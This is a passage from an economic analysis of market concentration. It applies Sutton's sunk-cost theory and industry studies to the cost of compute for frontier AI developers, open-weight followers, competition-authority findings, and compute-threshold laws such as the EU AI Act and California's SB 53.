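| $100 billion | 32 | 3.7 | $7.2 billion |

In the smallest market, better quality would not pay for itself, so the two cases are the same. When sales grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, existing firms spend ten times as much, and newcomers have to match them. The outlay reaches $7.2 billion in the last row because the market is large and customers respond to quality. Someone who saw only that row might miss this and conclude that the outlay had kept everyone else out.

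Sutton wanted a result that did not depend on the details of any one model, such as Cournot competition. His bound, from *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), sets a minimum for the market share of the largest firm. Suppose a firm that spends k times as much as its highest-spending rival can earn a profit, before that spending, of at least a fraction a of the whole market's sales. If the largest firm has a share C of the market, no firm can spend more than about C × S on quality, because no firm's revenue is higher than that. A challenger could then outspend everyone for k × C × S and earn at least a × S. For the existing set of firms to last, this must not be profitable, so

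C ≥ a/k

If a firm could earn half of the market's sales by spending five times as much as the leading rival, the largest firm must have at least 10% of the market. S cancels out here too. When extra spending wins few customers, a is small, and the bound allows a fragmented industry.

Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examines twenty food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the products, such as salt and sugar, differ little between producers, and firms advertise them little. For these products, the lowest concentration found among markets of a given size fell towards a low level as markets grew. For heavily advertised products, such as breakfast cereals and soup, the estimated minimum combined share of the four largest firms stayed at around a fifth of the market.

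Symeonidis similarly found that larger markets in British manufacturing were less concentrated where technology determined sunk costs, but that this relationship did not hold in industries with a lot of advertising or research.

In his 1998 book, Sutton found that high spending on research and development did not by itself lead to concentration. For example, makers of flowmeters, which measure how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe, spend heavily on research. But buyers need many different kinds, so a firm that outspends its rivals on one kind wins only a small part of the market. The minimum level of concentration was high mainly in industries where research spending was high and most customers wanted the same kind of product.

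A bound sets only a minimum level of concentration, and an industry can exceed it for other reasons, such as mergers. An average relationship between spending and concentration can therefore miss or misstate the pattern. For that reason, Sheldon urges care with such correlations in *The Biotechnology Sector*.

### Why the ratio cannot settle the matter

The capital-labour ratio does not appear in any of these formulas. If the smallest firm that can survive in an industry needs twice as much capital and twice as many workers, its ratio stays the same, but entry costs twice as much. The table applies the free-entry formula to three hypothetical industries, each with sales of $10 billion a year, and assumes that a firm must commit the full cost to enter.

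| Yearly capital cost of the smallest viable firm | Yearly staff cost | Capital cost divided by staff cost | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $1 million | 3 | 50 |
| $300 million | $100 million | 3 | 5 |
| $40 million | $360 million | 0.11 | 5 |

An industry with a ratio of 3 can have fifty firms or five, and so can an AI industry whose developers have a compute-to-staff ratio of 3. The last industry has five firms even though staff make up nine-tenths of its costs.

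Spending on staff can also be harder to recover than spending on capital. If a shipping company fails, it can sell its ships, but a failed software company can't get back the salaries it paid to write a program nobody wants. Of two firms with the same total outlay, the one with the higher capital-labour ratio may therefore face much less risk.

Large-company auditing is the clearest case of a concentrated industry that needs little capital. Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG had combined revenue of about $212 billion in their 2024 financial years and employed about 1.5 million people, or roughly $140,000 per person. Most of that revenue pays employees and partners, leaving little for capital. Britain's competition authority found in 2019 that the four firms audited 97% of the country's 350 largest listed companies. Even if they split that work equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about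 2,350, well into the highly concentrated range.

A multinational company needs an auditor with offices in dozens of countries and a name that investors trust. Both take decades to build and have almost no resale value. Smaller companies don't need either, and thousands of small firms compete to audit them.

American farming is close to the opposite case, with more capital per worker but many firms. The US agriculture department counted 1.9 million farms in its 2022 census, and farm assets were worth around $4 trillion, or about $2 million per farm. If about 4.4 million people work on farms (3.4 million farmers and roughly a million hired workers), each works with about $900,000 of capital, compared with $200,000 at the hypothetical bottling plant. Many farms are tiny, but about 105,000 have yearly sales above $1 million, and these produce more than three-quarters of output. Roughly four-fifths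 of farm capital is land and buildings, which farmers can usually sell if they quit, and a farm reaches an efficient size long before it produces a noticeable share of the national harvest.

Hotels also need a lot of capital. A basic American hotel with 100 rooms can easily cost $15 million to build and may employ 25 people, which is $600,000 per employee. The country has about 60,000 hotels and thousands of owners. Brands are much more concentrated than ownership. Marriott's brands cover more than 9,000 hotels worldwide, but the company owns or leases fewer than 1% of them. It specialises in advertising, reservations and reputation, the kind of spending Sutton had in mind, and leaves most of the capital to others. Counting brands would therefore give far fewer firms than counting owners.

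Dry bulk and container shipping both use expensive ships with small crews, but container shipping is much more concentrated. A large new dry bulk carrier, which transports cargo such as iron ore or grain, costs about $70 million. With two crews of 22 taking turns at sea, that is about $1.6 million of capital per seafarer. There are more than 13,000 dry bulk ships, and even the largest owner has less than a tenth of total capacity. Container ships have crews of about the same size, but four lines operate more than half of the world's container capacity.

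A bulk carrier usually takes one customer's cargo from one port to another, so a company with a single ship can compete. A container line runs regular services between many ports, which requires a large fleet and a network of offices and terminals. Owners in both businesses can sell their ships second-hand. The difference in concentration is explained by the smallest scale at which a company can offer the service, not by capital per worker.

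### What researchers found when they compared industries

Despite exceptions, capital-intensive industries may still be more concentrated on average. Ornstein, Weston and Intriligator argued in *Determinants of market structure* (1973) that the capital-labour ratio describes an industry's technology better than the usual estimates of efficient plant size do. Schmalensee's 1989 survey cites this study and others as strong support for a positive correlation between capital intensity and concentration among American manufacturing industries. The survey gives no typical size for the relationship, and the finding does not cover industries outside manufacturing, such as farming, hotels, shipping and accounting.

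Most studies in the survey start with the share of the market that an efficient plant would supply. In the United States, Canada, Japan and several European countries, industries where this share is larger are consistently more concentrated. After allowing for plant scale, some studies also find that concentration rises with the amount of money needed to build such a plant, but this amount generally explains concentration less well than the plant's market share does.

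Jeong and Masson (1990), in *Market Structure, Entry, and Performance in Korea*, included both plant scale and capital requirements in one regression, using data on 62 Korean manufacturing industries between 1976 and 1981. They measured concentration by the combined market share of the three largest firms. Their scale variable was the market share of a typical large plant, adjusted for how much less productive smaller plants were. Their capital variable was the same market share multiplied by the industry's total assets, which approximates the cost of the plant. The regression also included advertising, growth and the recent entry of new firms.

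| Industries | Number | Plant scale | Capital cost of a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 1.43 (5.1) | 0.30 (2.8) |
| Consumer goods | 32 | 1.63 (4.7) | 0.63 (1.5) |
| Producer goods | 30 | 1.27 (2.4) | 0.28 (1.8) |

The numbers in brackets are t-statistics, which divide each estimate by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. In the full sample, higher capital cost is associated with higher concentration after allowing for plant scale, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for scale and becomes uncertain when the sample is split. Together, the variables account for about 60% of the differences in concentration. Banking and investment were less developed in Korea than in richer countries at the time, so a large outlay may have been harder to finance there.

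*A Simultaneous Equation Analysis of Advertising, Concentration and Profitability* (Pagoulatos and Sorensen, 1981) covers 47 American food and tobacco industries in 1967 and measures scale by the capital cost of an efficient plant. The four largest firms had a higher combined market share in industries where an efficient plant cost more, with an estimate about 2.6 times its standard error. Because the study uses capital cost to measure plant scale, it cannot separate the effects of the two.

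Market size had a smaller effect than the free-entry formula implies. If Pagoulatos and Sorensen used natural logarithms, their estimate means that an industry with twice the sales had a four-firm share only about 3 percentage points lower. Under the formula, doubling a market that has room for ten firms lowers the share by 12 points, from 40% to 28%. Industries with more advertising were more concentrated. Both results fit Sutton's theory, which came ten years later. So does a finding in Schmalensee's 1989 survey that the same industries tend to be concentrated in every rich country, and that industries in large economies are not much less concentrated than those in small ones.

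There are three reasons to doubt that these regressions show capital causes concentration. First, researchers usually estimated efficient plant size from existing plants. When a few firms own a few huge plants, that estimate will be high whatever the technology requires, so part of the correlation comes from how plant size was estimated. Second, changes in estimated plant scale explained changes in concentration much less well than the level of scale explained the level of concentration. Third, engineers' estimates suggested that leading firms, especially American ones, were larger than efficiency required.

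Concentration can also arise without any difference in capital. If every firm grows by a random percentage each year, some have long runs of luck, and the largest firms' share rises over time even though none is more efficient. According to the survey, mergers added a good deal to concentration outside the United States. In *Determinants of Industry Concentration and Dispersion*, Jamison and Tecza (2024) found higher concentration in industries with higher productivity, more regulation and more mergers, and lower concentration in those with more imports.

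Direct evidence that capital requirements keep firms out is weaker than the evidence linking those requirements to concentration. In Korea, Jeong and Masson found slightly less entry where plants cost more, but the estimate was less than half its standard error. Profits were also lower in those industries, whereas one would expect higher profits if the cost of a plant protected existing firms. The studies in Schmalensee's survey more often found that entry was lower where efficient plants were large or expensive, although researchers could rarely separate the effects of size and expense. Even so, there was substantial entry between 1950 and 1966 in four of nine American industries that earlier researchers had judged to have very high barriers.

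## Does the cost of compute limit how many companies can build frontier AI?

The cost of compute limits how many companies can reach the frontier much more than how many can build capable models. Reaching the frontier takes several billion dollars a year in R&D compute, which few companies can afford. Following some months behind costs much less. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two smaller Chinese developers, each spent less than a twentieth as much on R&D compute as OpenAI had in 2024, and both sell their own models.

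### The cost of entry

R&D compute is an entry cost because a developer has to pay for it before it has anything to sell. Inference compute grows with the number of customers, so a newcomer needs little of it at first. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, about $8 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too low, since OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.6 billion for R&D that year. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

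Only a small part of this money is spent training the models that customers use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
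| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest pays for experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that are never released. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute spending from the share prospectuses. They then estimated how many calculations it took to train each released model and converted that into dollars, using a range of assumptions about chip rental prices and how fully the chips were used. The results are rough. One MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's R&D figure also excludes hardware it owns.

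Forecasts of training costs have sometimes been too high. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in April 2024 that current models cost close to $1 billion to train and that the cost would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI spent roughly that much on all its R&D compute in 2025, so no single OpenAI model from that year can have cost close to $10 billion.

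### Leading and following

A company that already knows which ideas work can skip many of the experiments. If it needed only the final training runs, it could have reproduced OpenAI's 2024 models for about $480 million instead of $5 billion. Companies can learn what works from publications, rumours and the behaviour of a rival's model. They can also train their own model on the rival model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

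If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of a leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Total spending on R&D compute is more informative than these shares. MiniMax spent about 1/35 as much as OpenAI, and Z.ai about 1/23 as much. Their models were weaker than OpenAI's but good enough to sell.

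Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of 2026 cost about $12 billion at a yearly rate. If entry costs that much, the free-entry formula implies that a market with sales of $100 billion a year has room for about three firms. With MiniMax's entry cost, it has room for about 27. The formula assumes that every firm's product is equally good, but followers usually have to charge less, so neither number is a forecast.

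### How much of the cost is sunk

A developer that leaves the market can't get back the chip time it used for experiments and training. It may be able to sell the resulting model, but a model that has fallen behind is worth little. R&D compute is therefore almost entirely a sunk cost.

The chips themselves are easier to transfer to another company. At least in 2026, a company with more chips than it could use profitably had no trouble renting them out. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

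It is less clear how much a developer could recover by subletting its chips in a worse year. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which made subletting attractive. If AI demand fell, many developers would try to sublet at once. A developer committed to paying $10 billion a year for chips would recover only $5 billion if rents halved, so half its commitment would be a sunk cost. Contracts that forbid subletting would make the loss larger.

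### Whether the cost rises with the market

Developers' spending has grown along with their sales, as Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs predicts. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it has used the money to secure more chips.

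The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has fallen. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that by November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a popular ranking based on users' preferences. The leading developers chose to keep increasing their spending because they expected better models to win more business, though no technical requirement forced them to.

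In Sutton's theory, the minimum level of concentration depends on how much of the market a firm can win by outspending its rivals. That share could be large in AI, because one model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, whereas a maker of flowmeters has to develop a separate product for each type of customer. But in late 2024 the leading models were close substitutes. Users preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked developer's only 57.7% of the time.

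### Concentration from chips to customers

The market for AI chips is highly concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024, but that figure excludes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of about 20 million from all suppliers. Nvidia's share was therefore at least 65%, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,200. But competition is growing. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

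Ownership of the chips is more spread out. Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter of the total at the end of 2025, and Meta had between 10% and 12%. Those two shares contribute about 760 points to the index. Since nobody owned more than Google, the other owners can add at most about 1,430 points, which puts the index between 760 and 2,190. The bottom of that range is unlikely because Amazon and Microsoft are also large owners.

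The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the electrical capacity of the company's rented data centres, and its estimate for xAI on what is known about Colossus. For Anthropic, it relied partly on an OpenAI memo that guessed at Anthropic's capacity. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it estimated how many chips the parent company has and then the share that goes to the AI laboratory, which is the weakest step.

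The world total is also uncertain, because chips take time to install after a supplier sells them. With a delay of three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. With six months, the number was about 12 million. Epoch AI later published these estimates for each developer:

| Developer, December 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
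| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

Together they come to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. They would be about half of 12 million, though a longer installation delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. The rest of the world's AI chips ran, among other things, smaller developers' models, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

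As a separate market, the five companies have an index of about 2,220, so they are highly concentrated by US standards. The index ranges from about 2,060 to 2,810 if each estimate can fall anywhere within its interval. Most of this result comes from counting only five companies, since any market with five firms has an index of at least 2,000. With all users of AI chips included, the five contribute only about 330 points, and the index would stay below about 930 as long as no other user had more than 10% of the total.

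Renting chips to a competitor shows that compute is available, but it can also raise concentration. If the 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1 moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and nothing else changed, the concentration index for the five companies would rise from 2,220 to 2,360.

Sales of AI models are harder to measure than compute but look more concentrated. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% through products based on OpenAI's models, and Google 7%, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra. The index was therefore at least 2,470, and higher if OpenAI and Microsoft count as one supplier. For 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts and these eight companies made all sales, the index would be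 about 4,150. Adding a third American company of the same size, representing Google and others, would lower it to about 2,940.

### Could two companies use most of the world's compute?

Epoch AI describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

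which reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 84% after five. OpenAI's computing power did roughly quadruple in both 2024 and 2025, and the world total roughly tripled in 2025, so the assumed rates have some basis.

The two companies can't keep growing this fast for long, because once they used most of the available chips, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require annual investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double each year. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. The scenario also leaves out other buyers, such as Google and Meta, which own their chips and have uses for them besides frontier AI.

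A newcomer's access to chips depends on how many the leading companies leave for others. In 2025 they left more than half, and a company wanting 100,000 chips would have been a small customer in a large market. If two companies used 80% of the chips, a newcomer would have to outbid them or wait for suppliers to build more.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models give the best evidence that a company can build a capable model without the leaders' budgets. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days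 behind.

The gap widens every day until the next open-weight release, so its size depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's other figures, all measured at release, are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures suggest no steady trend.

Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index, and six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better show how models handle new problems.

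A short lag saves little money by itself. If the leaders' spending grows fourfold a year, a follower three months behind that had to repeat all their work would still spend 71% as much as they do. Developers with far smaller budgets stay within months of the leaders, so they must be getting similar results for less money, through distillation, published ideas or more efficient methods. This would be harder if the leaders became better at protecting their methods.

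The gap between public releases also understates the leaders' advantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep stronger models for internal use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1 for two months before releasing it, Kimi was about five months behind what Anthropic's researchers could use. Moonshot presumably also had Kimi for a while before releasing it, which would offset part of the difference.

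### Whether newcomers can get chips

A new company can enter the market by renting compute instead of building data centres. According to Epoch AI, xAI rented from Oracle at least through 2024, though it also built its own data centre, Colossus. Within 17 months of its founding in 2023, xAI had a model in the top three on a widely used ranking. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence of how open the frontier is to anyone willing to spend enough. But xAI's founder, Elon Musk, could raise billions of dollars more easily than almost any other founder.

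A company that rents compute avoids a large upfront investment but still pays a large yearly bill. Renting a fleet the size of SpaceXAI's at the end of 2025, the smallest of the five, would cost $7 billion to $11 billion a year at $1.30 to $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. Those prices are from 2024 and 2025, and the leading developers have since bid them up, as Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals showed.

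Long contracts also reserve capacity before newcomers can bid for it. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion cover many years of future supply, much of which it can't cancel. Because it has to pay for those chips whether or not it uses them, Anthropic loses little by serving customers at low prices, and potential competitors have to expect that. If Anthropic grew more slowly than planned, though, it might have to sublet some of its capacity at low prices, which could help newcomers.

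### Korinek and Vipra on natural monopoly

Korinek and Vipra describe two opposing trends, rising development costs and a growing market. Developing a leading model has a high fixed cost, while answering one more question costs little, so the largest developer can spread its fixed cost over the most customers. As that fixed cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone most cheaply. A growing market can support more developers, but in 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

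Korinek and Vipra also compare AI with online platforms such as search engines and social networks, many of which began with fierce competition and ended with one or two dominant companies. Network effects are weaker in AI, since someone using ChatGPT gains little when a stranger joins. But user habits and economies of scale favor large companies in both industries, and AI has an additional feedback loop because the developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster. If the loop is strong enough, the leader pulls further ahead with each model. Policies that might counteract this include making it easier to switch providers, sharing data and research, and giving outsiders quick access to the best models, although Korinek and Vipra warn that some forms of openness could create safety risks.

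When Korinek and Vipra wrote, competition was so intense that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Since then revenue has grown faster than costs, at least at Anthropic, where compute has fallen sharply as a share of revenue. In their terms, the market is growing faster than the outlay, which should leave room for more developers. So far, though, the largest part of the growth has gone to existing leaders, and the number of companies at the frontier has hardly changed.

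### What competition authorities found

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, identifies three risks. Companies that control important inputs such as chips or data could restrict rivals' access to them. Companies that are already powerful in other markets could steer customers towards their own AI. Partnerships between large companies could strengthen both kinds of power. The authority counted more than 120 new models between September 2023 and March 2024, so its worry was less about the number of developers than about their dependence on Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. Its chief executive said: ["When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns."]

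Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined three partnerships in detail. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The agreements gave the developers discounted computing power and required them to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff thought the deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips, and harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers. The cloud companies also received confidential information that could help them build competing models. The staff listed these as areas to watch and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented from the report.

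Suppliers have not restricted OpenAI's or Anthropic's access to compute, as some feared they would. OpenAI, which once had to use Microsoft's cloud, signed contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, both of which build competing models. Suppliers evidently earn enough from renting chips to be willing to help a rival, at least while it pays high prices. Smaller developers may have had more trouble getting compute, since a cloud company loses much less revenue by turning them away.

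The authorities have acted more concretely on their concern about products that customers already use. In October 2026 the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) recommended giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the CMA to impose rules on the company's conduct. According to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026), possible measures cover how Microsoft bundles its software and how easily other developers can connect their products to it. Such rules could help an AI developer with a good product reach office workers, but they wouldn't lower the price of its chips.

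### Explanations other than compute

Meta's experience shows that compute alone is not enough to lead in frontier AI. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, yet it was still trying to catch up with the leaders. It used much of that computing power to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, but it could have moved more of it to frontier AI. Instead, its most visible effort in 2025 was recruiting. It spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and it offered leading researchers enormous pay packages.

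Talent may limit entry even though developers spend less on it than on compute. Training a researcher who can build frontier models takes years, so higher pay mostly moves researchers from one company to another. Compute and talent are also hard to separate. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, as Korinek and Vipra point out, and a newcomer without chips has to pay extra to attract them.

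Data probably matters less for entering the market than for keeping a lead. Newcomers can train on public text, although 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawler in one study that Korinek and Vipra cite. Established developers also learn from their customers' conversations. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on user feedback could help closed developers stay ahead. But if each additional conversation teaches a model less than the one before, a smaller developer gains more from new data than a larger one, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

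Distribution helps explain sales. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and came close to it on Moonshot's own tests (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Yet the six leading Chinese companies together, with models only months behind, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A small difference in quality is unlikely to account for all of this gap. Some customers distrust Chinese suppliers, many already have contracts with American ones, and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Another explanation, which leads back to compute, is that many people will pay much more for the best model than for one that is nearly as good, especially for difficult work.

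The difficulty of raising money is partly a compute barrier, because a company needs so much money mainly to pay for chips and data centres. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI. If a newcomer's lenders charged four percentage points more interest than Anthropic's suppliers pay, the same data centre would cost it $1.5 billion more a year. That extra cost would be a barrier to entry even by Stigler's strict definition. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the leaders' growth, but its case study is Anthropic, which has revenue and large companies willing to guarantee its suppliers' debts.

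Compute is the largest cost of reaching the frontier and probably enough to exclude most companies, but it doesn't determine which of the few that can afford it will succeed. Talent seems to matter more among those companies, and distribution matters more for turning a good model into sales.

### Whether the ratio predicts the number of firms

The compute-to-staff ratio adds almost nothing to this analysis. Z.ai spent 2.7 times as much on compute as on staff in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic spent 2.8 times as much in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic's compute cost 47 times as much as Z.ai's. MiniMax, a follower like Z.ai, had a higher ratio than Anthropic, at 3.8. A leader's spending on R&D compute relative to the size of the market is a far better guide to how many leaders there can be.

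The ratio can also change while the cost of entry stays the same. A developer that gains customers needs more inference compute, which raises its ratio without making it more expensive for others to train a model. Reliable ratios exist for only three developers, too few to test statistically whether the ratio predicts anything about competition.

The compute-to-staff ratio shows which price changes would affect a newcomer most. If a company spends $3 on compute for each dollar on staff, its combined bill would rise by 75% if compute prices doubled and by 25% if pay doubled. At a ratio of 1, either change would raise the bill by 50%.

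## Are a few compute-heavy developers easier to regulate than many small ones?

A few compute-heavy developers are easier to find and count than many small ones, and governments can more easily cut off their supply of chips, but they are not necessarily easier to audit. A regulator that watches only a few companies has fewer others to compare each one with, and punishing any of them is riskier.

### Finding and counting compute

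*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Officials can measure compute and check what a developer reports. They can also keep chips from someone, because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone with access to a trained model can copy it. A few companies dominate the main stages of chip production. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

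The amount of computation in a training run is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The table shows what it takes to reach the two amounts of computation that appear most often in legislation. It assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, costs $2 an hour to rent and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

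| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7 million | 69 million |
| Rental cost | $14 million | $140 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Electricity | 4.5 megawatts | 45 megawatts |

A site drawing 45 megawatts uses as much electricity as roughly 35,000 American homes, so the local power company will notice it, whereas a 4.5-megawatt site is hard to distinguish from any other data centre.

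Outside observers can detect a data centre more easily than a particular training run inside it. Even at SpaceXAI, which had the smallest fleet of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, the larger run in the table would occupy only about 5% of its chips. An inspector would need the company's records to tell that run from other work. Concentration therefore helps a government find out which developers have a lot of compute, but is little help in finding out how they use it.

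Controlling who gets chips is also hard. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s working together, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in three weeks.

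### What the laws cover

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so they know in advance which rules will apply.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it poses such a risk. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

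California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those above the law's revenue threshold must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Later amendments replaced this spending threshold with California's revenue test. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

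| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

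Neither American law requires an outside audit. California's law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but lets them choose the assessors and the terms.

The thresholds are low for the leading developers but high for some of those behind them. SpaceXAI's whole fleet could perform 10^26 operations in under five days. At the prices above, the $142 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025 would have bought about 10^26 operations in total, and most of the money went on experiments and other work rather than final training runs. California's law therefore probably doesn't cover any of the models MiniMax released in that period, although some Chinese developers with modest budgets are only months behind the frontier.

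### How many models cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have crossed the American one (90% confidence intervals). They estimated how much compute the world will have for AI and what share will go to training, then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

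The number of models so far is consistent with the lower end of the forecast. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, there would be about 114 by the end of 2028, and more if the pace increases as chips get cheaper. There will be far fewer companies than models, since each leading developer releases several models a year.

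A threshold can instead rise with the largest model. Kumar and Manning find that around seven models released each year are within a factor of about three of the largest one, and around 15 are within a factor of ten. Because these counts stay steady from year to year, a regulator's workload would too, but some models would drop out of oversight because someone had built a bigger one, even if their risks had not changed.

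### Training compute as a measure of risk

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model from the United Arab Emirates with more than twenty times as many parameters. By the formula above, training Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much computation as training Falcon 180B.

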